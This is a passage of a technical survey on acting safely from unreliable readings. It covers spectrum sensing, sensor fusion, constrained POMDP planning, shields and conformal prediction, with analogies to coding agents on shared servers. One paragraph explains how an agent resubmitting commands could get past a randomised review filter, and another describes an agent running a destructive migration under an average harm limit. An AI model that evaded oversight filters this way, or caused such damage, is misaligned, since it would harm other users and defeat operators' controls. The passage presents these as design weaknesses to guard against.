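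Other detectors look for correlation between measurements, which a transmitted signal often has and pure noise is assumed to lack. This replaces one assumption about the noise with another. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (2016) derives lower bounds on an SNR wall for such detectors when the noise is even slightly correlated.

Extra knowledge is also not always available. *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G* (Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) considers mobile base stations that would share frequencies with satellites. The first desirable property it lists for a detector is that it needs no advance knowledge of the satellite's signal. An energy detector has this property, which is also why it is subject to the wall.

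### Users the sensor cannot detect

A better detector does not help with the hidden receivers described earlier, whose transmitters are outside the radio's detection range. Suppose a radio disturbs any licensed receiver within 1 km and detects transmitters up to 3 km away, while licensed receivers can be up to 5 km from their transmitter. A transmitter 6 km away may then be serving a receiver that the radio would disturb, and the radio will never detect that transmitter.

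Extending the range to 6 km would fix this on open ground, but the radio would have to detect weaker signals. If power falls with the fourth power of distance, a common rule of thumb for links near the ground, a transmitter's signal is 16 times weaker at 6 km than at 3 km, which may put it below the SNR wall. The radio would also stay silent for many transmitters whose receivers are nowhere near it. A hill or a building can still block the signal from a transmitter well inside the range.

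Let h be the share of licensed transmissions that never reach the sensor. During these, the sensor reports "free" as often as it does on an idle channel, so for an agent that trusts its readings

**p = h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)δ**

With h = 10% and the detector from the example (δ = 5%, ε = 8.9%), p is about 14%. With a perfect detector, p is still 10%. Neither detector can meet a harm limit of 5%, and a laboratory test of the detector would not reveal this, because h depends on where the radio is.

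Feedback can mislead the agent further. In Chen and colleagues' model, an acknowledgement proves that the channel was idle. That inference fails when a hidden receiver is nearby, because the radio's data can reach its own receiver and still ruin reception at the hidden one. The radio then updates its belief in the wrong direction.

One remedy is to protect everywhere the receiver could be instead of trying to locate it. Sohrabi and colleagues propose this for mobile satellite receivers whose locations are unknown. Base stations listen for the satellite's transmissions. Once they confirm a signal, every base station inside the satellite's beam stops using the affected frequencies until sensing shows that the satellite has finished. A beam can have a radius of tens or hundreds of kilometres, so a single receiver may keep base stations across a whole region off those frequencies. Sohrabi and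 colleagues still expect useful gaps in the satellites' spectrum use, because satellites use only part of their spectrum in any one place and switch off beams that serve no one.

This does not work when the satellite is the receiver, because detecting its downward transmissions does not show what it is trying to receive. For that case, they use limits on how much power a base station radiates above the horizon. Those limits apply whether or not a satellite is receiving, so they do not depend on sensing.

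### Readings that go out of date

Even a perfect reading describes only the moment of measurement. Chen and colleagues simulate three channels, each idle half the time, which switch between busy and idle at different rates. When the first channel is free, it stays free in the next slot with probability 0.8. A perfect "free" reading is therefore wrong 20% of the time after one slot, 32% after two and 39% after three. The error rate approaches 50%, at which point the reading is no better than a guess.

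The other two channels switch faster, and a one-slot-old "free" reading is wrong 40% of the time on the second and 60% on the third. On the third channel, an agent that trusted old readings would do worse than one that guessed at random. The reading is still useful there, but only to an agent that knows how the channel behaves and expects a free channel to become busy.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that licensed users start and stop only at slot boundaries, and that the radio senses and transmits within one slot. Users who don't follow these slots can return during a transmission. If free periods last one second on average and end at random, a 50-millisecond transmission has a 4.9% chance of running into a returning user. That nearly uses up a 5% limit even if the sensor makes no errors. Shorter transmissions reduce the risk, but the radio then has to sense more often,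 which leaves less time for sending data.

Other agents can also make a reading out of date. If fifty agents check an idle server at the same moment, all fifty correctly read it as free, and together they may overload it.

When a shared resource is used on a known schedule, predicting that use helps more than sensing it faster. Satellites follow known paths, so the base stations in Sohrabi and colleagues' proposal can clear the frequencies before a satellite's beam arrives. They can also keep sensing to detect changes that aren't in the schedule.

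### Combining several sensors

If one sensor misses too much, an operator can add others and combine their reports. Captain and Joshi analyse rules that declare the channel in use when any sensor reports it, when all of them do, or when some minimum number do. For three of the example's detectors, if their errors are independent, the rules give:

| Rule for declaring "in use" | Missed detections | False alarms |
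|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 8.9% |
| Any of three | 0.0125% | 24% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| All three | 14% | 0.07% |

Under the "any" rule, k sensors miss a transmission only if all of them miss it, so the combined miss rate is δ^k. The two-out-of-three rule reduces both misses and false alarms, which changing a single detector's threshold cannot do.

The SNR wall remains, however, and adding a badly calibrated sensor can raise it. In one of Captain and Joshi's examples, the first sensor's noise power is uncertain by 1 dB and the second's by 0.5 dB. Alone, the second sensor could reliably detect signals down to 0.23 times its noise. When the two sensors are combined under the "any" rule with a shared threshold, that limit rises to 0.37, because the threshold must be high enough to avoid false alarms at the noisier first sensor. Giving each sensor its own threshold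 would avoid this.

The δ^k calculation is much more fragile, since it depends on the sensors missing different things. Suppose each sensor still misses 5% of transmissions, but 2% of all transmissions come from behind a hill that blocks all three. Write c for this shared part and δ′ for each sensor's miss rate on everything else, which is about 3%. The combined miss rate under the "any" rule is

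**c + (1 − c)δ′^k**

For three sensors this comes to 2.0%, which is 160 times the 0.0125% in the table. Ten sensors behind the same hill would do no better. Testing each sensor on its own would show a 5% miss rate whether or not the hill exists. To measure c, the operator has to send known signals from many places and count how often all the sensors miss the same one.

The obvious way to reduce c is to spread the sensors out, which is easy when a satellite beam covers many base stations. Putting three radios on one roof mostly adds cost and does little to reduce c.

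Dhaka and colleagues point out that sensors run by different parties may also send false reports. If one sensor in the two-out-of-three scheme always reports "free", both others must detect the signal, and the miss rate rises from 0.7% to almost 10%. Under the "any" rule, a single sensor that always reports "in use" shuts everyone out. Dhaka and colleagues suggest recording the reports on a blockchain and tracking each sensor's reputation. A tamper-resistant record would help identify a dishonest sensor afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the reports are true.

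### Checks on software services

Many online services provide a *health check*, an address that replies "OK" as long as the program is running. The reply often takes almost no work and may not involve the database or the queue where requests are piling up, so the check can pass while other users' requests time out. It misses this kind of overload almost every time, and repeating it does not help. Checking from three different countries does not help either if all three checks receive the same stored reply.

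Timing real requests is closer to what an energy detector does, and it can run into the same wall. Suppose the normal response time drifts between 79 and 126 milliseconds over the day for reasons the agent cannot see, and an overload worth avoiding adds 40 milliseconds. However many requests the agent times, an average of 120 milliseconds could mean a healthy service at a slow hour or an overloaded one at a fast hour. Knowing the queue length, for instance, would settle it, but only the resource owner can supply that. Sensing also consumes the resource. On GitHub, an agent that sends one test request before every real one uses half of its hourly allowance on tests.

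Hidden users are common too. Before deleting a database table, a coding agent may check that no program is connected to it. If it checks on the twentieth, it will miss a report that runs on the first of each month.

Software, unlike radio, has a remedy for stale readings. Programmers call the problem *time of check to time of use*. For example, an agent reads a file and decides that it is safe to overwrite, but a colleague saves a new version before the agent writes. With a *conditional write*, the agent sends its change along with the version number it last saw, and the server refuses the change if that number is no longer current. The server checks and writes in one step, so the file can't change in between. The version-control system Git has an option of this kind for overwriting a shared branch.

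A conditional write relies on the resource owner to check it, and the check covers only the item that carries the version number. If an agent changes the format of a shared file that nobody else has edited, the server will accept the write, and a program that depends on the old format will still break.

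## Deciding whether to act on an unreliable reading

An agent that acts on every "free" reading disrupts a share δ of other people's use of the resource. The agent must ignore some of these readings if δ is above the harm limit, and can take some extra risk if δ is below it. Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how often a radio should act on each reading, and which sensor setting makes the best use of the limit.

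### The radio's decision problem

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of its surroundings. A *constrained POMDP* adds a limit on a cost. In Chen and colleagues' basic version:

- The *state* records which channels are busy and which are idle, so three channels have eight possible states. It changes from slot to slot as a *Markov chain*, which means that the probabilities for the next slot depend only on the current state.
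- The *action* has three parts: which channel to sense, where to set the sensor's threshold, and how likely the radio is to transmit after each reading.
- The *observation* is whether an acknowledgement arrives.
- The *reward* is the number of bits delivered.
- The *limit* is Pr(act | in use) ≤ ζ, for every channel and every slot.

The radio tries to deliver as many bits as it can over a fixed number of slots.

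The radio uses the reading in deciding whether to transmit, but updates its belief from the acknowledgement alone. The transmitter and its receiver have to move to the same channel in the next slot, and they do this without extra messages by computing the same belief. They can't rely on their sensor readings for this because the readings may disagree, but both know whether the receiver sent an acknowledgement.

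The first simulated channel from the previous section stays idle from one slot to the next with probability 0.8 and goes from busy to idle with probability 0.2. Suppose the radio assigns a 50% probability to the channel being idle, and transmits whenever its sensor, with δ = 5% and ε = 8.9%, reads "free".

- If an acknowledgement arrives, the channel was certainly idle. The belief for the next slot is 80%.
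- If none arrives, either the channel was busy or a false alarm kept the transmitter silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was idle is (0.5 × 0.089) / (0.5 × 0.089 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 8%. The belief for the next slot is 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.2 ≈ 25%.

While the radio is elsewhere, its belief about this channel drifts back towards 50%. To use the channel most likely to be idle, the radio should therefore stay after a success and leave after a failure. It should do the opposite on the third simulated channel, which stays idle with probability only 0.4 and goes from busy to idle with probability 0.6. There, a success lowers the belief for the next slot to 40% and a failure raises it to 58%.

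### Why acting and learning do not compete

In most POMDPs, an agent sometimes has to give up reward now to learn something useful for later. Chen and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears when the radio chooses its sensor setting and its access rule. Their *separation principle* divides the problem into two steps:

1. For each channel, find the sensor setting and access rule that deliver the most data in the current slot within the collision limit.
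2. Keep these fixed, and choose which channel to sense so as to deliver the most data over all the slots.

A cautious rule might transmit in 60% of idle slots and a bolder one in 90%, with both staying within the limit. An acknowledgement is equally informative under either rule, but a missing one is less ambiguous under the bolder rule because the radio leaves fewer idle slots unused. The bolder rule therefore gives the radio more information as well as delivering more data.

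In the proof, when an acknowledgement is missing under the cautious rule, the radio's belief is a weighted average of two beliefs that it could tell apart under the bolder rule. Knowing which of the two applies can't worsen the radio's prospects, because it could ignore the information.

The second step needs no collision limit because the first step already keeps collisions within the limit on every channel. The second step is therefore an ordinary POMDP, which existing algorithms can solve. Choosing a channel still means balancing sending data now against gathering information for later. Always sensing the channel most likely to be free is optimal when all channels behave alike and independently, but not in general.

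The model also assumes that transmitting doesn't affect when licensed users start and stop. The separation principle doesn't cover a coding agent whose requests add to a server's load, because acting now can make the server less available a minute later.

### How often to act on each reading

Let f_free be the probability that the radio transmits after a "free" reading and f_busy the probability that it transmits after a "busy" one. The collision limit is then

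**p = δ · f_free + (1 − δ) · f_busy ≤ ζ**

A "free" reading is more likely on an idle channel than on a busy one, so the radio gets more data per collision by acting on "free" readings first. This gives the access rule:

- If δ > ζ, transmit after a "free" reading with probability ζ/δ, and never after a "busy" one.
- If δ < ζ, always transmit after a "free" reading, and transmit after a "busy" one with probability (ζ − δ)/(1 − δ).
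- If δ = ζ, follow the sensor.

With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.20, the radio transmits after 0.05/0.20 = 25% of "free" readings. If δ is 0.02 instead, it transmits after every "free" reading and after 0.03/0.98 ≈ 3% of "busy" readings.

A designer who can adjust the threshold has a simpler option. Chen and colleagues prove that the best setting is δ = ζ, together with full trust in the sensor. For the energy detector from the previous section and a limit of 5%, their formulas give:

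| Missed detections δ | False alarms ε | Acts on "free" | Acts on "busy" | Share of idle slots used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | always | 3% | 77% |
| 5% | 8.9% | always | never | 91% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 50% | never | 49% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 25% | never | 25% |

The collision rate is 5% of busy slots in every row. Missing too many busy slots loses more data than raising too many false alarms, and Chen and colleagues found the same in their simulations.

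The best rule does not depend on the radio's belief. On a channel that is busy 95% of the time, about half of the radio's transmissions collide, but the licensed user still loses only 5% of its slots. The limit restricts only the licensed user's losses.

An operator could use the same rule for a filter that checks a coding agent's commands. If the filter misses 20% of harmful commands and the limit is 5%, a random quarter of the commands that pass could run at once, while a person reviews the rest. This keeps p at 5% if the reviewer catches every harmful command. However, an agent can resubmit a command, whereas a radio cannot recover a lost slot. If every attempt gets a new one-in-four chance of skipping review, a persistent agent will eventually run nearly every harmful command that the filter misses, and p will climb back towards 20%. The operator would have to make the random choice once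 per command, then recognise rewordings of that command and apply the same choice to them.

### Wrong about the traffic or wrong about the sensor

The formula for p contains δ and the two access probabilities, but nothing about how often channels are busy or how they switch, so a wrong traffic model did not change the collision probability in Chen and colleagues' test. The test used three channels, ten slots and ζ = 0.05. With transition probabilities off by up to 20%, the radio chose worse channels but lost less than 4% of its throughput.

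An error in δ has a direct effect on the licensed user. When the radio assumes a δ of at least ζ and follows the rule, its actual collision rate is

**p = ζ · (true δ / assumed δ)**

If the true δ is 0.15 but the radio uses 0.05, collisions triple, even if its traffic model is accurate. Over 10,000 slots on a channel that is busy half the time, the licensed user has 750 collisions instead of 250.

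Unnikrishnan and Veeravalli (2008), in *Algorithms for Dynamic Spectrum Access with Learning for Cognitive Radio*, address this weakness. They impose the same limit in every slot and also meet it without using the traffic model. In their system, several radios send their measurements to a decision centre over a dedicated control channel. The centre updates its belief from these measurements, which carry more information than whether an acknowledgement arrived. The arrangement also keeps transmitter and receiver on the same channel, but requires the extra control channel.

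They then suppose that nobody knows the exact distribution of the licensed signal at the sensors. The simple response is to design for the worst case. To allow for signals no stronger than the noise, an operator would lower the energy detector's threshold from 16.4 to about 7.9, which raises false alarms from 8.9% to 64%. If the signals are in fact as strong as in the earlier example, the radio misses only 0.3% of them and wastes most of the idle slots for no benefit.

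Unnikrishnan and Veeravalli's algorithm instead learns the unknown parameter of the distribution while it runs and still keeps to the limit. It outperformed the worst-case design, and they prove that the learning converges. However, the true distribution must belong to a family that the designer chose in advance. If a hill blocks some licensed transmissions from every sensor, the measurements made during those transmissions contain no signal for the algorithm to learn from.

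### Where the separation principle stops

The principle still holds for a radio that can sense several channels at once, if it treats each channel separately. But this wastes information if the channels are correlated, as when one licensee tends to use two of them together. Chen and colleagues simulated a radio that sensed three of four correlated channels per slot. Combining the raw measurements from all three raised throughput much more than combining the "busy" and "free" readings, because a reading omits much of the information in the measurement.

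This improvement weakens the guarantee. To combine the measurements, the radio needs the probability of each pattern of busy channels. It takes these probabilities from its belief and uses them to set its detection threshold. If the traffic model is wrong, the threshold can now be wrong too, and the collision rate can exceed the limit.

Deciding jointly about several channels can help even when the channels are independent. Suppose the radio transmits on a narrow channel and a wide one together, or on neither. An acknowledgement on the narrow channel shows that the radio was also transmitting on the wide one, so a missing acknowledgement on the wide channel must mean that it was busy. The radio may give up some data on the narrow channel to learn this, so acting and learning conflict again.

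Other researchers limit collisions over the long run instead of in each slot. *Delay Optimal Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (2011) bounds the average number of collisions in proportion to how often the licensed user transmits. *Dynamic Profit Maximization of Cognitive Mobile Virtual Network Operator* (2012) lets the spectrum owner set a tolerable number of collisions per unit of time for each channel. Under these limits, the radio can risk more collisions in the slots where it has most to gain. The licensed user gets weaker protection, because a 5% average over 10,000 busy slots allows 500 collisions, which may all come in a row.

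One way to enforce a long-run average is a *virtual queue*, which *Delay Optimal Joint Scheduling-and-Power-Control for Cognitive Radio Uplinks* (2016) uses for interference. The queue is a running count of how far the radio has exceeded its allowance:

**new backlog = max(old backlog + interference − allowance, 0)**

The radio transmits less when the backlog is high. After K periods, the average interference is at most the allowance plus the backlog divided by K, so the long-run average stays within the allowance if the backlog grows more slowly than K. With an allowance of 0.05 collisions per slot, one collision adds 0.95 to the backlog, which takes 19 collision-free slots to clear. The queue corrects for errors in the traffic model but, like Overman and Bayati's controller, includes only observed harm.

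The traffic model also matters again without the assumption of fixed slots. *Spectral and Energy Efficiency in Cognitive Radio Systems with Unslotted Primary Users* (2017) limits the share of the radio's transmission time that overlaps with a licensed transmission. After a "free" reading, this share depends on how likely the channel is to be busy despite the reading and on how soon an absent licensed user tends to return.

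### Putting a price on the cost

Most constrained POMDPs have no separation principle. In the usual general form, the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b by

**b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s)**

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s. The agent predicts where each state leads, then gives more weight to the states that explain the observation well.

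Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that an agent's best action may depend on everything it has done and observed. Finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general even with a known model, and if the model is unknown, the number of samples the agent needs can grow exponentially.

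The standard approach puts a price λ on the cost and maximises

**reward − λ · (cost − limit)**

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary POMDP. The algorithm raises λ when the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

The three plans from the section on choosing what to limit show why limiting average harm often leads to randomised policies. The fast plan has a reward of 10 and a harm of 6, the careful plan 9 and 2, and the minimal plan 6 and 0. Suppose the limit is 1. If the penalty per unit of harm is below 1.5, the agent chooses the careful or the fast plan and exceeds the limit. If the penalty is above 1.5, it chooses the minimal plan and leaves the allowance unused. At exactly 1.5, the careful and minimal plans tie. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average harm of 1 and an average reward of 7.5, which is higher than the minimal plan's 6, but half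 of the runs cause a harm of 2, twice the limit.

Penalising each action can also split a large problem into smaller ones. *Using Age of Information for Throughput Optimal Spectrum Sharing* (2025) considers a radio that may use at most L channels per slot and incurs a penalty for each collision. The radio can analyse each channel separately if the cap of L applies to its average use over time, rather than to every slot, and each transmission carries an additional penalty. It can then rank the channels by the transmission penalty at which transmitting stops being worthwhile, called the *Whittle index*, and use the top L. The designer fixes the collision penalty in advance, so it does not guarantee any particular collision rate.

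Computing a policy for every possible belief is feasible only for small problems. Larger ones call for *online planning*, in which the agent plans from its current belief just before it acts. CC-POMCP, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with a tree search:

1. Simulate a possible future, adding its actions and observations to a tree.
2. Update the tree's estimates of total reward and total cost.
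3. Raise the price if the estimated cost from the root of the tree is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then take one real action.

*C-MCTS* (2023) explains that the planner updates the penalty weight after every simulation instead of solving the problem fully at each weight. If time runs out before the weight settles, the chosen action may break the limit. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) proposes updating the weights recursively to make such planning less short-sighted.

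*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) describes an earlier, more cautious method by Undurti and How. The method searches a fixed number of steps ahead, estimates later costs with a conservative policy computed beforehand, and discards any branch that looks unsafe.

### What a limit on the expected total allows

Even a perfect solution may produce unwanted behavior. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 50%, and driving over rocks costs 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the limit on expected cost is 5.

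The expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. The optimal policy sends the rover in even after a report of rocks, because the two cases average exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*. Similarly, a coding agent under an average limit could run a database migration after a test has shown that it will probably destroy other people's data, provided that most runs produce no such warning.

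Their remedy is to apply the limit again at every step. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit, whatever the agent has observed. The agent keeps track of this through a remaining budget:

**new budget = (old budget − expected cost of the action) / γ**

γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. After a report of rocks, the rover must now take tunnel B. After a report of no rocks, it may enter tunnel A, where 20% of the time it will hit rocks and incur a penalty of 10. The remedy stops the agent from knowingly exceeding its budget, though the agent may still exceed it by chance. It also removes the need to randomise.

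In six test problems, a near-optimal solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs overran this budget in 36% to 75% of runs, while Ho and colleagues' algorithm never did. Replanning at every step with the ordinary solver still led to overruns in five of the six problems. Ho and colleagues' algorithm reduced the reward from 11.98 to 11.77 in one problem and from 10.78 to 6.61 in a larger one. Part of the larger drop may come from the 300-second planning limit, since the new algorithm scales less well. It may also fail to finish on some problems.

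*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tracks a remaining budget, but its agents observe the full state and can deduct what each action actually used. An agent with incomplete observations can deduct only the harm it expects to have caused others, so any harm its model omits does not reduce the budget.

### Methods from 2026

Zaccaria and colleagues' method learns a policy without a model of the resource. It treats the last l actions, together with the observations around them, as if they were the full state, and it adjusts a price on the cost as it learns. This works if old observations lose their influence on the belief by a factor of at least 1 − κ at each step, a property called *filter stability*. The error in the estimated total cost is then at most

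**2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²**

The designer can tighten the agent's limit by this amount, so that any policy that meets the tighter limit in the simplified model also meets the real limit.

As the history length l increases, the error bound shrinks quickly, but the number of possible histories grows quickly too. Suppose κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so the total cost is at most 10. With l = 5 the error bound is 6.25, which is too large to be useful. With l = 10 it is 0.2, but an agent with four actions and five possible observations then has about 51 trillion histories to distinguish. In the tests, which used a 7-by-7 grid, the average violation fell close to zero during learning, and longer histories improved the result.

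The guarantee covers the average cost of all the policies the agent tries while learning, so a policy with no cost can offset one with twice the permitted cost. Zaccaria and colleagues say explicitly that they do not guarantee that each policy, or even the final one, stays within the limit. An agent could therefore do considerable harm while learning on a live shared platform. The method also assumes that the agent receives the cost of its actions as it learns, and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

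Other recent methods change what the limit applies to. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes safety at each moment from safety over a whole run, since small risks add up over many steps. Its filter corrects the agent's actions to keep the probability of staying safe for the entire run above a stated level. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) gives a condition under which a limit on the probability of a violation holds throughout the gaps between readings, as well as at the readings themselves.

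*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces an action's average loss with its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen percentage. If an action has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise does no harm, its average loss is 2, but its CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 40. An agent that plans with CVaR will avoid rare disasters that barely affect the average, as long as its belief gives them roughly the right probability.

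All the planning methods above take the agent's observations as given. An operator or resource owner might instead ask what the agent would have to observe to be able to stay within a given limit. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) studies a formal version of this question, which is whether the states can be grouped so that an agent able to distinguish only a certain number of situations can keep its expected cost below a threshold. Konsta and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can answer this in every case, although it may still be answerable for a particular system.

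## Relying on a model of the resource: shields

The planners in the previous section weigh how likely each state is, so they may let an agent take an action that is probably harmless. A *shield* tracks every state the resource could be in, however unlikely, and blocks any action that would be unsafe in even one of them. It can enforce a hard limit, which must hold with probability 1, but only if its model of the resource is correct.

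### How a shield works

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a shield for POMDPs that works as follows:

1. List the states that the resource could be in at the start.
2. After each action, use the model to find every state that could come next.
3. Take a reading and remove the states that could not have produced it.
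4. Allow the actions that are safe in every remaining state, and block the rest.

The shield repeats steps 2 to 4 as long as the agent runs. An action counts as safe only if it also leaves the agent with a safe next action, whatever the next reading is. If stopping a database conversion halfway would corrupt the data, the shield has to check the whole conversion before the agent starts it.

For example, suppose a shared server is free, busy or saturated, and its load changes by at most one level per time step. The agent can run a large job, run a small job or wait. A large job overloads the server unless it is free, and a small job overloads it only when it is saturated. Waiting is always safe, and every job ends within its time step. The agent gets a reading by timing one request. A fast reply can come only from a free server, a medium reply from a free or busy one, and a slow reply from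 a busy or saturated one.

| Time step | Possible under the model | Reply | Still possible | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free, busy, saturated | fast | free | large job, small job, wait |
| 2 | free, busy | medium | free, busy | small job, wait |
| 3 | free, busy, saturated | slow | busy, saturated | wait |
| 4 | free, busy, saturated | fast | free | large job, small job, wait |

The medium reply in time step 2 is ambiguous, so the shield blocks the large job. It would block it even if 99% of medium replies came from a free server, whereas a planner that allows a 5% risk per job would let the job run.

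Earlier readings can settle an ambiguity. If the agent had known that the server was saturated one step before, a medium reply could only mean "busy", because the load can't fall by two levels at once.

This kind of shield can use a reading only if it rules out a possible state of the resource. If an energy detector ever misses a signal and reports "free" on a busy channel, its "free" readings can't rule out "busy", so a radio behind such a shield would never transmit.

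### What the model must include

The shield needs to know which transitions and readings are possible, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that it keeps the agent out of the forbidden states if the model includes every transition that can occur and every reading that each state can produce. Including transitions that never occur does not weaken this guarantee, though it may cause the shield to block more actions.

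A shield can fail if its model leaves out a single transition. Suppose a nightly backup can take the server straight from free to saturated, but the model doesn't include this transition. The server is free in time step 1, the backup starts, and the next reply is slow. Under the model, the server can now only be free or busy, and a slow reply rules out "free". The shield therefore treats the server as busy and allows a small job, which overloads it. If the model had included the transition, "saturated" would have remained a possible state and the shield would have allowed only waiting.

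Some errors in the model show up during use. If a reading could not have come from any state on the list, the list becomes empty, and the operator knows the model is wrong. The backup never empties the list, because the slow reply could have come from the "busy" state.

Carr and colleagues also build shields that keep the agent out of dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach its goal. These shields require the model's transitions to match the real ones exactly, because a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal.

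### Experiments and computing costs

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six small grid worlds, where agents had to avoid traps, patrolling robots or running out of fuel. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, each of which could contain at most one violation. Averaged over the six worlds, agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with a shield committed none. Giving agents the list of possible states without blocking any actions did not make them safe.

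The zeros follow from the proof, because the researchers computed each shield from a correct model of its grid world. The experiments so provide little evidence of how often a model of a real server would be correct, but they do show that a shield can help an agent learn. In a maze with traps, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. When it chose at random among the moves the shield allowed, it reached the exit after about 47 steps.

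Computing a shield took from 2 seconds for a world with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976. The shield works with sets of states, and n states form 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, which is about 137 billion for 37 states. The software avoids listing them all, but the worst-case amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of states.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation needed by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a small shield for each part separately. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a dangerous exit. At run time, each shield receives the possible current states that lie in its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow. The parts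 must together cover every state, and each must include any starting states that lie within it.

| Grid world | One shield | Several small shields |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 by 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 10 by 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, 16 by 16 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 by 20 | over 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Pursuit by a faster robot, 16 by 16 | over 100,000 s | 9,601 s |

Agents with small shields also committed no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

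The largest complete model whose size Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu list has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest for which they could compute a single shield. They claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but these figures support a smaller gain. They also divided the models by hand.

Real platforms are much larger than this. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a server give more than a million states. An operator would have to describe the server coarsely, which makes it easier to overlook a transition.

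### When the agent misperceives the state

Many agents infer the state with a neural network, which can be wrong about any reading. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, deal with this by having the network report a set of states large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. They use *conformal prediction*, which in its standard form has these steps:

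1. Collect M readings whose true state is known and that played no part in training the network.
2. Score each reading by how badly the network did, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true state.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new reading, report every state whose score is at or below the threshold.

The reported set then contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability of a miss, meaning a set that leaves out the true state, is at most α. This guarantee requires the new reading and the calibration readings to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

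With 99 calibration readings and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.15. If the network assigns a reading 80% free, 17% busy and 3% saturated, the set is {free, busy} and the shield blocks the large job. If it assigns 95% to free, the set is {free} and the job can run.

The guarantee is an average over all readings. If the server is saturated 2% of the time, the network could leave that state out every time it occurs and still achieve 98% coverage. An operator who cares most about saturation could calibrate on each state separately, but would then need enough examples of a saturated server.

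Scarbro and colleagues first compute which actions would be acceptable if the agent always perceived the state correctly. An action is acceptable in a state if, after taking it, the agent could keep the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps at or below λ. The conformal shield then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state of the reported set.

### One step and a whole run

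Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that, for a single step, the agent's action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least 1 − α. Even this guarantee would assume that the agent perceives perfectly and makes the safest possible choices from then on. They don't prove it, because they calibrated on readings from an agent that acts at random without a shield. The shield changes which states the agent visits, so readings taken with the shield on are not exchangeable with the calibration readings. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new readings with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

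They do prove a bound for a whole run, but only for an agent that perceives every state correctly, starts safely and always has an allowed action. Over n steps,

**P(failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n**

With λ = 10%, the strictest value tested, the bound is 96% after 30 steps. Actual failure rates may be far lower, but this bound alone gives little assurance.

The case study simulates an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A simulated robot took 5,500 pictures, of which 825 were used for calibration and another 825 for testing. The network sorted each picture into one of 15 states (five positions by three headings), and the agent could go left, right or straight on. The researchers tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, λ values of 10%, 20% and 30%, and runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the conformal shield with an ordinary one that used only the network's single best guess.

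The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. With 95% coverage, it could also raise the probability of completing the run. With 99% and 99.5% coverage, the sets of states were often so large that no action was acceptable in all of them. The agent then got stuck, so it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Failures fell at these levels partly because some agents stopped before they could fail.

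These probabilities come from a calculation, not from driving the robot. The model draws a new perception error at each step according to how often the network made that error on the test pictures. On a real taxiway, glare or a worn line could cause the same error many steps in a row.

An operator who accepts a 5% risk over 100 steps can work backwards to the miss rate. The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the chances at each step:

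**100 · α ≤ 5%, so α ≤ 0.05%**

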